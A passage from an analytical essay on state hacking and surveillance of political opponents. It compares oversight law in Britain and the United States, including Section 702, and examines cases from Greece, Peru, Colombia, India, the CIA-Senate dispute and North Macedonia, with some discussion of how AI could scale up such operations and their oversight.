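The weak point is that agencies do not routinely tell people about past hacking, so the tribunal depends on complaints from people who have guessed that they were hacked. Under the Act, agencies may hack to obtain the communications of members of Parliament only if the prime minister also approves. This protects legislators from an overzealous agency, but the prime minister may be the person with most to gain from an opposition leader's messages. In that case, the commissioner is the only independent check.

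Another gap is in the rules on AI. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* argued that British intelligence agencies are exempt from many of these rules and use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". The campaign group relied on leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements, so its account of the rules is stronger than its account of what the agencies do in practice. Agencies still need a warrant to hack a phone, but the exemptions matter afterwards, when software can search the data taken from it for a person's contacts, movements and opinions.

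### Criminal investigations in the United States

American law prohibits much of the government hacking that could threaten democratic institutions. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled without dissent that the government needs a warrant to wiretap people it regards as domestic threats to national security. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to be based on probable cause and to describe what officers will search. A federal judge with life tenure, or a magistrate judge appointed by such judges, decides whether to issue the warrant.

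Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants, including those for hacking. Since 2016 it has allowed a judge to approve remote searches of computers outside the judge's own district if a suspect has hidden their location. Agents must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose computer they searched or whose information they took, but a judge can let them delay. The US system is better on notification than the Hungarian, Polish or British system.

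The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. This exemption protects only agents who have legal authority from another source, such as a warrant. An FBI agent who hacked a senator's phone without such authority could still be guilty of a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, penalties range from up to a year in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage causes a death. But the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, decides whether to bring federal charges.

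Outsiders can learn little about how agents use these powers. The U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) counts 1,735 authorised wiretaps, but there is no comparable figure for hacking. In 2028 the courts will start counting wiretaps that use hacking tools, and they will publish the first figures in 2029, according to SC Media's *U.S. judiciary to publicly disclose use of hacking tools in wiretaps* (2026). Those figures will cover only the interception of live communications, so they will not include a search in which an agent hacks a phone and copies ten years of stored messages.

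Hacking for foreign intelligence will not appear either, as TechRepublic's *FBI Pegasus Records Expose a Blind Spot in US Spyware Oversight* (2026) points out. Plans that stop short of an intrusion will also be missing. The FBI obtained a licence for Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and in May 2021 officials drafted guidelines for using it in criminal cases. In July, the bureau told staff to stop, and the records do not show that it ever used Pegasus in an investigation. This suggests that internal restraint can work, but the public learned the details only from later court records.

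US federal agencies have hacked suspects for more than 25 years without publishing annual reports, as Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar pointed out in an August 2026 letter (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). The Justice and Homeland Security departments have public policies on devices that imitate mobile phone masts, but none on hacking. Wyden and Casar asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look for cases of misuse and to examine whether agencies keep adequate logs. They also asked whether agents tell judges when an operation involves unknown targets or many computers at once.

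The letter is good evidence that Congress knows little about the extent of government hacking, because two members who work on surveillance and law enforcement could not say how often federal agents hack Americans. It requests an audit but does not establish abuse, and it gives no example of agents hacking a political opponent.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, has bought Graphite, spyware made by the company Paragon. Graphite can secretly take control of a phone and collect its messages, photos and location, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. ICE has told members of Congress that it needs such tools against fentanyl traffickers and terrorist groups that use encrypted messaging. Those are ordinary reasons for police hacking, and the Fourth Amendment binds ICE as it binds the FBI. Still, in July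 2026 Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees homeland security, was demanding that ICE explain the purchase.

The Biden administration largely avoided commercial spyware (Starks, 2026, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*). A 2023 executive order barred agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. The order did not cover tools that agencies build themselves, with or without AI, and any president can revoke an executive order without Congress's approval.

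### Section 702

Foreign-intelligence law gives American officials a way to read some Americans' messages without hacking anyone. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allowed agencies to make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the procedures once a year but not the individual targets, who numbered about 350,000 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If an American writes to one of those targets, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the collection for that American's messages without a warrant.

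FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the FISA court approved the latest order in March and that agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Some members of both parties want to renew the section before the new Democratic majorities take office. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

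The lapse of Section 702 is evidence that Congress can still restrain the executive. Democratic support for renewing it collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Under Section 702, the director and the attorney general wrote the annual certification that went to the court. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, called Pulte "grossly unqualified" (Caldwell, 2026, *Storm Clouds Over Spy Power Talks in Congress*). Because the law had an expiry date, its opponents could end it by withholding the votes needed to renew it, even without enough votes to repeal it.

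When Section 702 lapsed, the rest of Title VII of FISA expired too, including a rule that intelligence agencies must get a court order before targeting an American abroad. An American politician travelling overseas now depends for protection on the Constitution and on an executive order that requires the attorney general's approval for such targeting. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft a further executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap in surveillance. Such an order would let the executive set the limits on its own power.

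Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked for information on protesters, journalists, donors to a congressional campaign and members of Congress. A leader might want to watch such people, but a search that breaks the rules is not necessarily part of a political plot.

The number of FBI searches for Americans' data then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. In a fact sheet, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports renewal, attributes the fall to a 2024 law that contained more than 50 reforms, and stricter approval rules probably explain part of it. In 2025 the number rose 34 percent to 7,413, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called a slight increase. In testimony to Congress, Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center argued that the true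 number might be much higher because the FBI does not track all its searches. Even so, the 94 percent fall from 2022 to 2025 suggests that rules can change an agency's behavior when the agency has to count its actions.

Congress may now be getting less information about government surveillance. In October two Democratic senators accused the administration of illegally withholding a secret court's findings from Congress until lawmakers renewed the programme, according to a WIRED story summarised in *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* (2026). Wyden had warned the Senate in April, in a speech titled *FISA* (2026), that the administration would abuse its surveillance powers against Americans. Lawmakers cannot test that prediction without seeing the court's findings.

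### A strict law without its overseers

A strict hacking law might require judges to approve every target, agencies to log every intrusion, and inspectors to read the logs. A new president could weaken this oversight without changing the law by replacing the inspectors with friends.

Honest officers would still obey the law, and a judge would still refuse a warrant to an officer who admitted wanting to hack the opposition. But officers willing to lie to the judge would have much less to fear, because nobody would check afterwards whether they had told the truth.

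In January 2025, US President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government departments. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum. In September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. She did not reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

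The comparison with the imagined country is limited because some checks on hacking survived the January dismissals. The inspectors general for the Justice and Homeland Security departments, who oversee the FBI and ICE, kept their jobs, as did the judges who issue search warrants. The American case still shows that a president can remove some overseers faster than a court can protect them.

A president also has little to fear from criminal law. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. The court ruled that absolute immunity covers a president's discussions with the Justice Department about investigations, even sham ones. It also barred judges from considering a president's motives when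 deciding whether an act was official.

Motive may be the only thing that makes political hacking a crime rather than an ordinary investigation. A president who told the attorney general to investigate a rival, and mentioned hacking the rival's phone, would have a strong claim to immunity. The officials who carried out the order would not have that immunity, and a later administration could prosecute them unless the president had pardoned them. That risk may be the most useful restraint left, because it gives officials a reason to refuse. Replacing them with an AI system would remove the people who have that reason.

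### A vague law and an independent court

A vague law can work better than its text suggests if judges are willing to impose limits. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that the Constitution generally required a warrant for searches of Americans' messages under Section 702, although the law itself did not require one for most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* notes that this was the first court to reach that conclusion and that the case is on appeal for the second time.

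Other judges disagree. The FISA court has held four times that searching messages the government already has is not a new search under the Fourth Amendment, according to *Section 702* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS compares it to the FBI reading a suspect's tax return, which the government already holds lawfully. The comparison is imperfect because taxpayers know the government will receive their returns, while people writing to a friend abroad don't expect it to receive their messages.

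The case also shows how much courts depend on someone bringing a complaint. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami in 2011 on terrorism charges, and the government told him about the Section 702 surveillance only after he had pleaded guilty. The ruling came more than thirteen years after his arrest, and the judge still let prosecutors rely on the evidence because agents had acted in good faith. If officials read a politician's messages to learn about a coalition deal, they have no reason to prosecute, so they have no reason to tell the politician.

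American courts usually won't hear challenges from people who only suspect they are being watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government would intercept their messages. The European Court of Human Rights did hear Szabó and Vissy, who were in much the same position.

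A court that continuously supervises an agency can identify abuses without a complaint from a victim. The FISA court reviews the surveillance programme every year and receives the government's reports of violations, so it was able to call the FBI's improper searches "persistent and widespread" even though most of the people affected did not know about them.

An opposition politician would probably be safer under a vague law overseen by an independent court than under a strict law whose overseers answer to the president, but only if the agency must go to the court before it hacks anyone and report honestly afterwards. The court's independence offers little protection if officials can start an operation without telling it.

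### One approval for thousands of targets

Lawmakers designed the ordinary search warrant for one place and one search, but the FBI has used it far more broadly. In 2015 the FBI took over a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse and obtained one warrant to hack the computers of people who logged in. Its software identified more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Several courts found that the magistrate judge had no power to authorise searches outside her district, but appeals courts let prosecutors use the evidence because agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. The 2016 change to Rule 41 gave judges the power to approve remote searches of this kind.

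A government hacking operation can be large without being intrusive. In 2021 a judge let the FBI enter hundreds of American servers to delete malicious code that hackers had left there. Agents took the same limited action on each server, so the judge could understand the whole operation from one application. A judge would find it much harder to approve an AI system that chose its own targets, used different methods on each and read whatever it found.

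Requiring a separate warrant for each target would keep the judge's decision meaningful, but it would take up judges' time. The hypothetical hacking unit described earlier could handle 180 targets a year without AI and 1,800 with it. If a judge needs two hours per application, 180 targets take 360 hours a year and 1,800 take 3,600, about the full-time work of two judges. Without more judge time, each of the 1,800 applications would get 12 minutes. Individual orders for the roughly 350,000 foreigners targeted under Section 702 in 2025 would mean about 1,400 applications every working day.

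Growth also makes later inspection harder, even if the government hides nothing and follows every rule about inspection. Suppose an inspector can read 90 files a year and ten of the unit's targets are political. With 180 targets, the inspector reads half the files and has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten political ones. With 1,800 targets, the inspector reads only 5 percent, and the chance of missing all ten rises to about 60 percent.

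AI could help the inspector as much as it helps the hackers, because a model that can sort stolen messages can also read every warrant application and flag those that mention a legislator, a judge or a journalist. This would work only if the agency kept complete logs, could not alter them and had to show them to the inspector. A bill that Senator Wyden's office (2026) announced in February would supply some of the missing information by making courts publish basic data about every surveillance order and making agents tell the court when they had searched the wrong device. An automated operation might search the wrong device many times before anyone noticed, so such a reporting rule becomes more useful as the number of targets grows.

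In *Szabó*, the Strasbourg court wrote that legal safeguards had to develop alongside surveillance methods that produce masses of data, and that existing guarantees needed strengthening. It declined to say how, because Hungary had failed to meet even the older standards.

In 2021 Britain's High Court ruled that, under an older law, ministers could not use general warrants to let intelligence agencies hack a broad class of property. The warrant itself had to be specific enough to show which property it covered. But the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 still allows one warrant to cover a group of people with a common purpose, and allows bulk hacking aimed mainly at people overseas. A commissioner reviewing such a warrant can judge whether its purpose is legitimate, but not whether there is good reason to hack each person.

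Rules written for single warrants can govern automated break-ins if lawmakers keep the requirement to justify each target and accept that this will limit the number of break-ins. These rules do much less to control how officials use the data afterwards. Once officials lawfully hold a million messages, they can ask an AI system who is planning to leave the governing party, and in many countries nobody outside the agency has to approve the question. AI contracts that allow any "lawful use" don't prevent this either.

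## Hacking used against courts, legislators, journalists and opponents

Premise 4 is that some officials want to weaken courts, legislatures, the press or their own rivals, and premise 5 is that hacking brings power that institutions cannot undo in time. Insiders, journalists and forensic experts have revealed several cases that help test both premises. Much of the evidence concerns phone taps and hidden cameras, because governments had those before hacking tools, but it still shows what officials do with other people's secrets.

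An intrusion has five main political uses:

| Use | Check it weakens most | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rivals' plans | Opposition parties, and newspapers that depend on secret sources | Greece |
| Finding material for blackmail | Legislators, judges and media owners with something to hide | Peru |
| Choosing whom to prosecute | Judges and legislators who investigate the government | Colombia |
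| Planting false evidence | Fair trials, and the activists and lawyers on trial | India |
| Disrupting work | Investigations by the legislature | United States |

These uses also occur outside dictatorships. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (October 2026) takes its spyware examples from Poland, Greece, Serbia, Egypt, El Salvador, the United States, Mexico, Sudan, Armenia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Inclusion does not prove that a government hacked its opponents. The American example, for instance, concerns the immigration agency ICE. The examples also do not establish how common political hacking is among the roughly 100 countries that have bought the tools.

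### Learning rivals' plans: Greece

In September 2021 Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament, was running to lead PASOK, a Greek centre-left party. Someone sent his phone a link meant to infect it with Predator, spyware sold by Intellexa. During the same contest Greece's National Intelligence Service (EYP), which had answered to the prime minister's office since 2019, was tapping his calls. The government admits the phone tap, which it calls lawful, but denies using Predator.

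A governing party that could hear such calls would learn which alliances a future opponent was planning and who was funding the campaign. Newspapers face a similar danger, because spying on a reporter's phone reveals the reporter's sources. EYP and Predator's operators also both spied on Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026). In total, the spyware's operators targeted more than 90 politicians, journalists and other public figures, as Courthouse News Service's *Athens court convicts four over Greece spyware saga* reports.

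The scandal broke in 2022, and the head of EYP and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their jobs over it. On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to Intellexa and a related company, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. It sentenced each of them to 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve no more than eight years because the offences were misdemeanours. Human Rights Watch's *Greek court finds spyware executives guilty* (2026) notes that the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. All four deny the charges. The appeal trial is due in December 2026.

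No court has decided whether the state was Intellexa's customer. Protothema's *Supreme Court Report on Wiretapping* (2024) says the Supreme Court's prosecutor found no link between Predator and any state agency in July 2024. Evidence at the later trial made that finding harder to accept. *The State of the Rule of Law in Greece* (HIAS Greece, 2026), a joint report by eight civil society groups that are critical of the government, describes an Intellexa vehicle inside EYP's restricted premises. It adds that the man whose bank card paid for text messages to Predator's targets had received the card from someone who admitted helping EYP. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that in July the victims' lawyer cited an Israeli court filing in which Dilian said he had sold the system to Greek authorities. This is good evidence of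 a sale, but it doesn't establish who chose the targets.

Prosecutors have refused three times this year to reopen the wider case. In April, Konstantinos Tzavellas, then the Supreme Court's prosecutor, decided that the trial had produced no "new facts", according to Greek Reporter's *Top Prosecutor in Greece Closes Door on New Wiretapping Probe* (2026). Tzavellas had supervised EYP and, according to reports that HIAS Greece cites, had approved some of its surveillance orders, including one against Koukakis. His successor refused in August and again on 17 November, when he shelved a complaint from a serving EYP employee, according to Newpost's *Υποκλοπές* (2026).

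Other institutions have tried to get answers, with little success. In April 2024 Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, required EYP to tell Androulakis why it had watched him, but by May 2026 EYP had not done so. That month EYP's head told a parliamentary committee that requests for surveillance often arrive orally and that the Androulakis file contains the order but no reasons for it. Even an inspector with full access to that file would not learn why he was tapped. Two days later the governing party voted down a parliamentary inquiry into EYP's links with Predator.

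Those who ran the surveillance have mostly escaped punishment. The surveillance does not seem to have done serious political damage to its best-known target, Androulakis. He won the PASOK leadership, the party gained votes in the 2023 election, and by late 2024 it was the largest opposition party in parliament. Nobody has shown what the listeners learned or whether they used it.

### Blackmail: Peru

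Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and kept receipts for his bribes. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used those receipts and his secret videotapes to work out how much he paid to corrupt each democratic check between 1998 and 2000.

Montesinos paid most judges $5,000 to $10,000 a month, two or three times their official salaries, and most of the politicians $5,000 to $20,000. The television channel with the largest audience received $1.5 million a month, and two others about $500,000 each. In total, he paid less than $300,000 a month for a majority in Congress, perhaps $250,000 for judges and more than $3 million for television.

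McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check, for two reasons. First, the channels had more bargaining power. Montesinos needed only some of the politicians and judges, so he could go elsewhere if one asked for too much. He bribed 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress, 12 to change parties and five to stay in their parties and inform. But he needed every widely watched channel, since a single honest one could expose him. Second, a broadcast reaches everyone at once. A citizen who knows that the government is breaking the rules has little reason to protest alone, and is more likely to act after seeing a broadcast that everyone else has seen.

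In the paper's notation, *V*(*M*, *J*) is the value to the ruler of controlling the media (*M* = 1 if controlled, 0 if not) and the judiciary (*J*, likewise). McMillan and Zoido argue that *V*(0, 1) = 0, because captured judges are worth nothing while television is free, and that *V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, because captured judges add to the value of captured television.

The difference in prices has other possible explanations. Channel owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have interested them. The judges had also lost much of their independence before Montesinos paid them, which partly explains their low price. By 1997, 73 percent of the judiciary held provisional posts and could be dismissed by the government. Judges with secure posts might be much more expensive to bribe.

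Montesinos used secrets as well as money. He tapped the phones of enemies and allies, and his agents hid cameras in a brothel and filmed people he wanted to influence. The films of bribes also gave him influence, because anyone who had taken cash on camera could not easily turn against him. He could have ruined Fujimori too, which made it hard for the president to dismiss him.

A phone now holds much of what those cameras were installed to record. Hacking would make this material easier to collect, and AI would make it easier to search. But blackmail would still require the victim to know about it, and the victim could then testify to the threat. Someone whose plans a government only reads may never find out, so a cautious ruler would blackmail far fewer people than they spied on.

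The network collapsed in September 2000, three and a half months after an election that gave Fujimori a third term. An opposition legislator obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a member of Congress to change sides. A small cable channel, the only one Montesinos had not bought, showed it repeatedly, and then the other channels showed it too. More than 1,400 people faced criminal charges. Fujimori pleaded guilty in 2009 to charges that included illegal wiretapping and bribery. Nobody has established how the tape left Montesinos's office or how many others existed. Estimates of the number range from about 2,000 to more than 30,000.

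The Peruvian case supports premise 4 more clearly than any other case here, and it supports part of premise 5, since Fujimori governed for ten years. The bribes and tapes helped keep his government in office, but it had other sources of strength. He had closed Congress by force in 1992, and he was popular for defeating an insurgency and ending hyperinflation.

### Choosing whom to prosecute: Colombia

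Most people have broken some rule or have a friend who has. A government that can read everyone's messages can search its critics' messages for offences and ignore the same offences by its supporters. Each charge may be true, so a court that examines the cases one by one may not see that the government is singling out its critics.

Colombia's intelligence service, the DAS, looked for material of this kind on the country's Supreme Court. From 2006 the court investigated members of Congress for links with right-wing paramilitary groups. Many of the members investigated were allies of President Álvaro Uribe, to whom the DAS reported. In February 2009 the magazine *Semana* revealed that the DAS had been spying on judges, journalists and opposition politicians. In three months it had reportedly recorded some 1,900 calls by Iván Velásquez, the assistant judge who coordinated the investigations.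 An agent later testified that she had recruited people who worked in the court, including a woman who served coffee and hid a recorder where the judges met.

The DAS also gathered financial information to look for connections between judges and criminals. Some of it reached the press as accusations, but no judge was successfully prosecuted as a result. The case is evidence that officials looked for grounds to charge the judges, but it is weak evidence that this method works.

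In 2015 the Supreme Court sentenced María del Pilar Hurtado, a former head of the DAS, to 14 years in prison and Uribe's former chief of staff, Bernardo Moreno, to eight years of house arrest. Uribe denies ordering the surveillance. His supporters regard the trials as political, and the court was indeed judging people who had spied on it.

The surveillance did not bring Uribe lasting control. The Supreme Court went on to convict dozens of legislators, and in February 2010 the separate Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on letting him seek a third term. He left office that August, and his successor dissolved the DAS in 2011. Several courts, with judges who were secure in their posts, were harder to subdue than one court would have been, even though the government was listening to some of the judges' conversations.

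### Planting false evidence: India

On 1 January 2018 violence broke out near Bhima Koregaon, a village in western India, during a gathering of Dalits, who rank lowest in the caste system. Police blamed a conspiracy by a banned Maoist group. Between 2018 and 2020 the authorities arrested 16 activists, lawyers and academics under an anti-terrorism law that makes bail hard to get. The main evidence included letters found on the laptop of Rona Wilson, a prisoners' rights activist. One letter appeared to discuss killing the prime minister.

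Defence lawyers sent a copy of the laptop's disk to Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics firm. Arsenal reported in 2021 that an intruder had controlled the machine for 22 months and had put the letters in a hidden folder. It found no sign that anyone had opened them there. Later reports by the firm described more than 30 planted files on Wilson's laptop and others on the computers of two more defendants, the lawyer Surendra Gadling and the priest Stan Swamy.

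Arsenal did not name the intruder. In 2022 the security firm SentinelOne told *WIRED* that someone had added a Pune police official's email address and phone number as recovery contacts on several defendants' hacked email accounts. Pune police had made the first arrests in the case. The National Investigation Agency, which took over the case in 2020, rejects Arsenal's findings. No court has ruled on whether the files are genuine, and prosecutors have charged nobody with planting them.

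The files harmed the defendants even without a verdict. Swamy died in custody in July 2021, aged 84. Wilson spent six and a half years in jail before the Bombay High Court granted him bail in January 2025, and his trial had still not started. Even if a court eventually throws out the evidence, the state will have silenced defendants in this position for years.

If the state did plant the files, it used a method that is most useful where courts are slow and detention before trial is long. The method would have been much riskier in a country that tried Wilson within six months and where a defence expert could examine the disk. But no one has tied the intrusion to a plan to keep a government in power, and the defendants were critics of the state rather than the heads of rival institutions. The case is therefore weaker evidence for premise 4 than for what an intruder can do to a trial.

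### Disrupting work: the CIA and the Senate

A legislative committee can investigate a secret service only if it can keep and read the service's documents. In 2009 the US Senate's intelligence committee began investigating the CIA's treatment of terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read the files at a building in Virginia, on a computer network the agency set up with a separate area for them.

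Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that the CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages from that area in February 2010 and about 50 more in May, both times without telling the committee. In January 2014 the agency also searched the staff's area to find out how they had obtained an internal review that contradicted the CIA's public position. After the search, the CIA's acting chief lawyer asked the Justice Department to consider charges against the staff.

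John Brennan, the CIA's director, at first denied that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's area, and that the complaint against the staff was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment, saying the rules about the shared network were unclear. The two sides still disagree about whether the CIA had promised to stay out and whether the staff were entitled to the internal review.

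The CIA delayed and distracted the investigation but did not stop it, and the committee published a summary of its findings that December. The case is also a poor example of premise 4, because the agency was trying to protect itself, not to keep a president in office. It barely needed to hack the computers because it owned them. Hacking laws cannot replace the protection a legislature gives up when it keeps its working papers on computers that belong to the executive.

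### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that covert cyber operations achieve much less than states expect. It treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in an opponent's system and turns the system against its owner. Three qualities determine how effective this is. *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. *Intensity* combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. *Control* covers both the system the attacker has entered and the effects of the operation.

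Maschmeyer claims that improving one quality tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study a system, so the attack is more likely to fail or have unintended effects. An attack on thousands of computers is harder to control than an attack on one. Maschmeyer tested the argument on five Russian operations against Ukraine. In one of them, the 2017 NotPetya attack, malicious software wiped computers across Ukraine within hours and then spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

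The study covers only what Maschmeyer calls active effects, meaning manipulating, disrupting or damaging a system, and leaves out collecting information. The trilemma therefore applies to planting evidence and disrupting work, but not directly to learning rivals' plans, gathering blackmail material or choosing whom to prosecute. A government that only wants to read messages can work slowly and does not need to make anything happen on the phone.

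Planting more files as evidence makes exposure much more likely. Whoever got into Wilson's laptop had 22 months and still left traces that a forensics firm could find. Suppose each planted file has a 2 percent chance of containing a mistake that a defence expert would notice. With 100 files, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A single proven forgery would give every other defendant a reason to challenge the evidence.

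Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected that the theory ignored several important factors. In a reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but maintained that these operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. This limit matters less to a leader who is expanding their own power than to coup plotters, especially if the leader was already reading legislators' messages when a crisis began.

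A government also has advantages at home that Russia lacked in Ukraine. Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that an operation has to stay hidden because a victim who discovers it can arrest the spies, cancel the stolen passwords and remove the software. An opposition leader can cancel passwords and remove software but can't arrest anyone. If the police answer to the person who ordered the hacking, the hackers remain free to start another intrusion after the first is discovered and stopped.

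AI helps hackers most by making them faster, as the Chinese campaign of 2025 showed. But an agency's structure can also slow it down. A War on the Rocks article attributes the slowness of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to a structure designed for patient intelligence work. A large agency might remain slow even with an excellent model, whereas a small group around a leader, with few lawyers and no committees, would get the full benefit.

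AI also raises intensity, since each operator can handle more targets. It has improved control less, because models still make mistakes and, in Irregular's tests, have barely improved at staying hidden. An AI system that planted a clumsy letter or damaged the wrong court's files could cause the scandal its operator was trying to avoid. The trilemma is therefore weaker but still holds, because a government with AI can have more of each quality than before but must still give up some control to gain speed and intensity.

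### When surveillance comes out

Premise 5 depends on whether an operation works, which Maschmeyer's argument addresses, and also on what happens if people find out about it. The best example of exposure hurting a government comes from North Macedonia. In February 2015 the opposition leader, Zoran Zaev, began playing recordings of phone calls at press conferences. He said Nikola Gruevski's government had tapped more than 20,000 people. In some of the calls, people who sounded like ministers discussed rigging votes, influencing judges and directing the news. Gruevski blamed foreign spies, and prosecutors charged Zaev with plotting a coup.

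Protests followed, and the European Union brokered a deal under which Gruevski resigned in January 2016 and a special prosecutor investigated the recordings. In the election that December, Gruevski's party still won 51 of 120 seats, against 49 for Zaev's. Zaev became prime minister in May 2017 only because ethnic Albanian parties joined him. In 2021 a trial court sentenced a former secret police chief, Sašo Mijalkov, to 12 years over the wiretapping. Gruevski had fled to Hungary in 2018 to avoid prison in a separate corruption case. His old party returned to power in 2024 under a new leader.

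Greece's government survived its own scandal much more easily, winning a no-confidence vote in January 2023 and keeping its majority in that year's elections. One reason may be that Macedonians heard the calls. The recordings exposed corruption that had nothing to do with wiretapping, and voters could judge the voices for themselves. Greeks learned that someone had targeted their politicians but not what the politicians had said, and the official investigation found that the state had no link to the spyware. McMillan and Zoido's point about television applies here, because the broadcasts gave everyone the same knowledge at the same moment. Outside pressure probably mattered too, since North Macedonia wanted to join the European Union and Greece was already a member.

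The Greek case could still do political damage. The Dnews gossip column *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών* (2026), which names no sources, reported on 1 December that the prime minister's office would like the appeal trial postponed until after the next election. If the report is true, the government expects a trial about events of 2021 to lose it votes more than five years later.

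Insiders were crucial to several of these exposures. Two employees of the Macedonian secret service copied the recordings that reached Zaev, which exposed surveillance of thousands of people. DAS agents testified about their own operations, and somebody got Montesinos's tape out of his office. Replacing such employees with AI would remove most potential leakers, which could make leaks less likely. But an automated system also keeps records, and one remaining technician could copy all of them, so any leak that did happen could be much larger.

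In Greece and India, by contrast, the evidence came largely from the victims' own devices. Technicians at the European Parliament found the Predator link on Androulakis's phone. This kind of exposure doesn't require anyone inside the government to act on conscience, so a government can't prevent it by using fewer operators. But the victim needs a reason to ask for a test and access to a laboratory that the government doesn't control.

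All this evidence comes from discovered operations, so hacking may be more successful than it looks. Suppose governments run 100 secret operations and half of them bring a lasting advantage. If outsiders learn about 10 percent of the successes and 50 percent of the failures, the public record will contain five successes and 25 failures. A historian would conclude that one operation in six works, when the true figure is one in two.

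The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because a phone tap that produces nothing useful seldom causes a scandal, so these failures are missing from the record too. Peru's archive is so detailed because the regime collapsed and prosecutors seized the tapes. A government that used the same methods but gave up power peacefully might have left nothing to study.

The public evidence does not establish that surveillance alone kept a government in power in any of these six countries. Fujimori also had popularity and the army's support, and Greece's governing party won its elections against a divided opposition. Based on the known cases, premise 5 is most plausible for harm to particular people, such as a defendant who spends years in jail or a source whose name a minister learns. It is much less certain for control of a whole country, and the missing cases prevent a confident answer either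 way.

### People who are never hacked

Surveillance can also benefit a government by changing the behaviour of people it never watches, because they think it might be watching them. The best evidence of this comes from mass surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 percent after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's programmes in June 2013. Few of the readers can have been real targets, and reading the articles was legal.

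Later that year, the writers' association PEN America surveyed about 520 American writers. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance, and 24 percent said they had avoided certain subjects in calls or emails. These figures are self-reported, and the most worried writers may have been the most likely to answer.

A study of East Germany by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch gives better evidence of cause and effect. The density of secret police informers differed between administrative districts, so the economists compared nearby places on opposite sides of a district border. Where there were more informers, people trusted one another and their institutions less, even years after the regime ended. Courts and parties rely on such trust. The effect of spyware in a democracy may be smaller, however, because East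 Germany was a dictatorship with a very large network of human informers.

None of these studies measured whether judges rule differently, legislators drop inquiries or sources stop calling reporters, which is what matters most for premise 5. These people have more to lose than a Wikipedia reader, but they also have lawyers, colleagues and a duty to carry on. Some react with defiance. Koukakis took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, and eight Greek victims sued Intellexa and people linked to it in July for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

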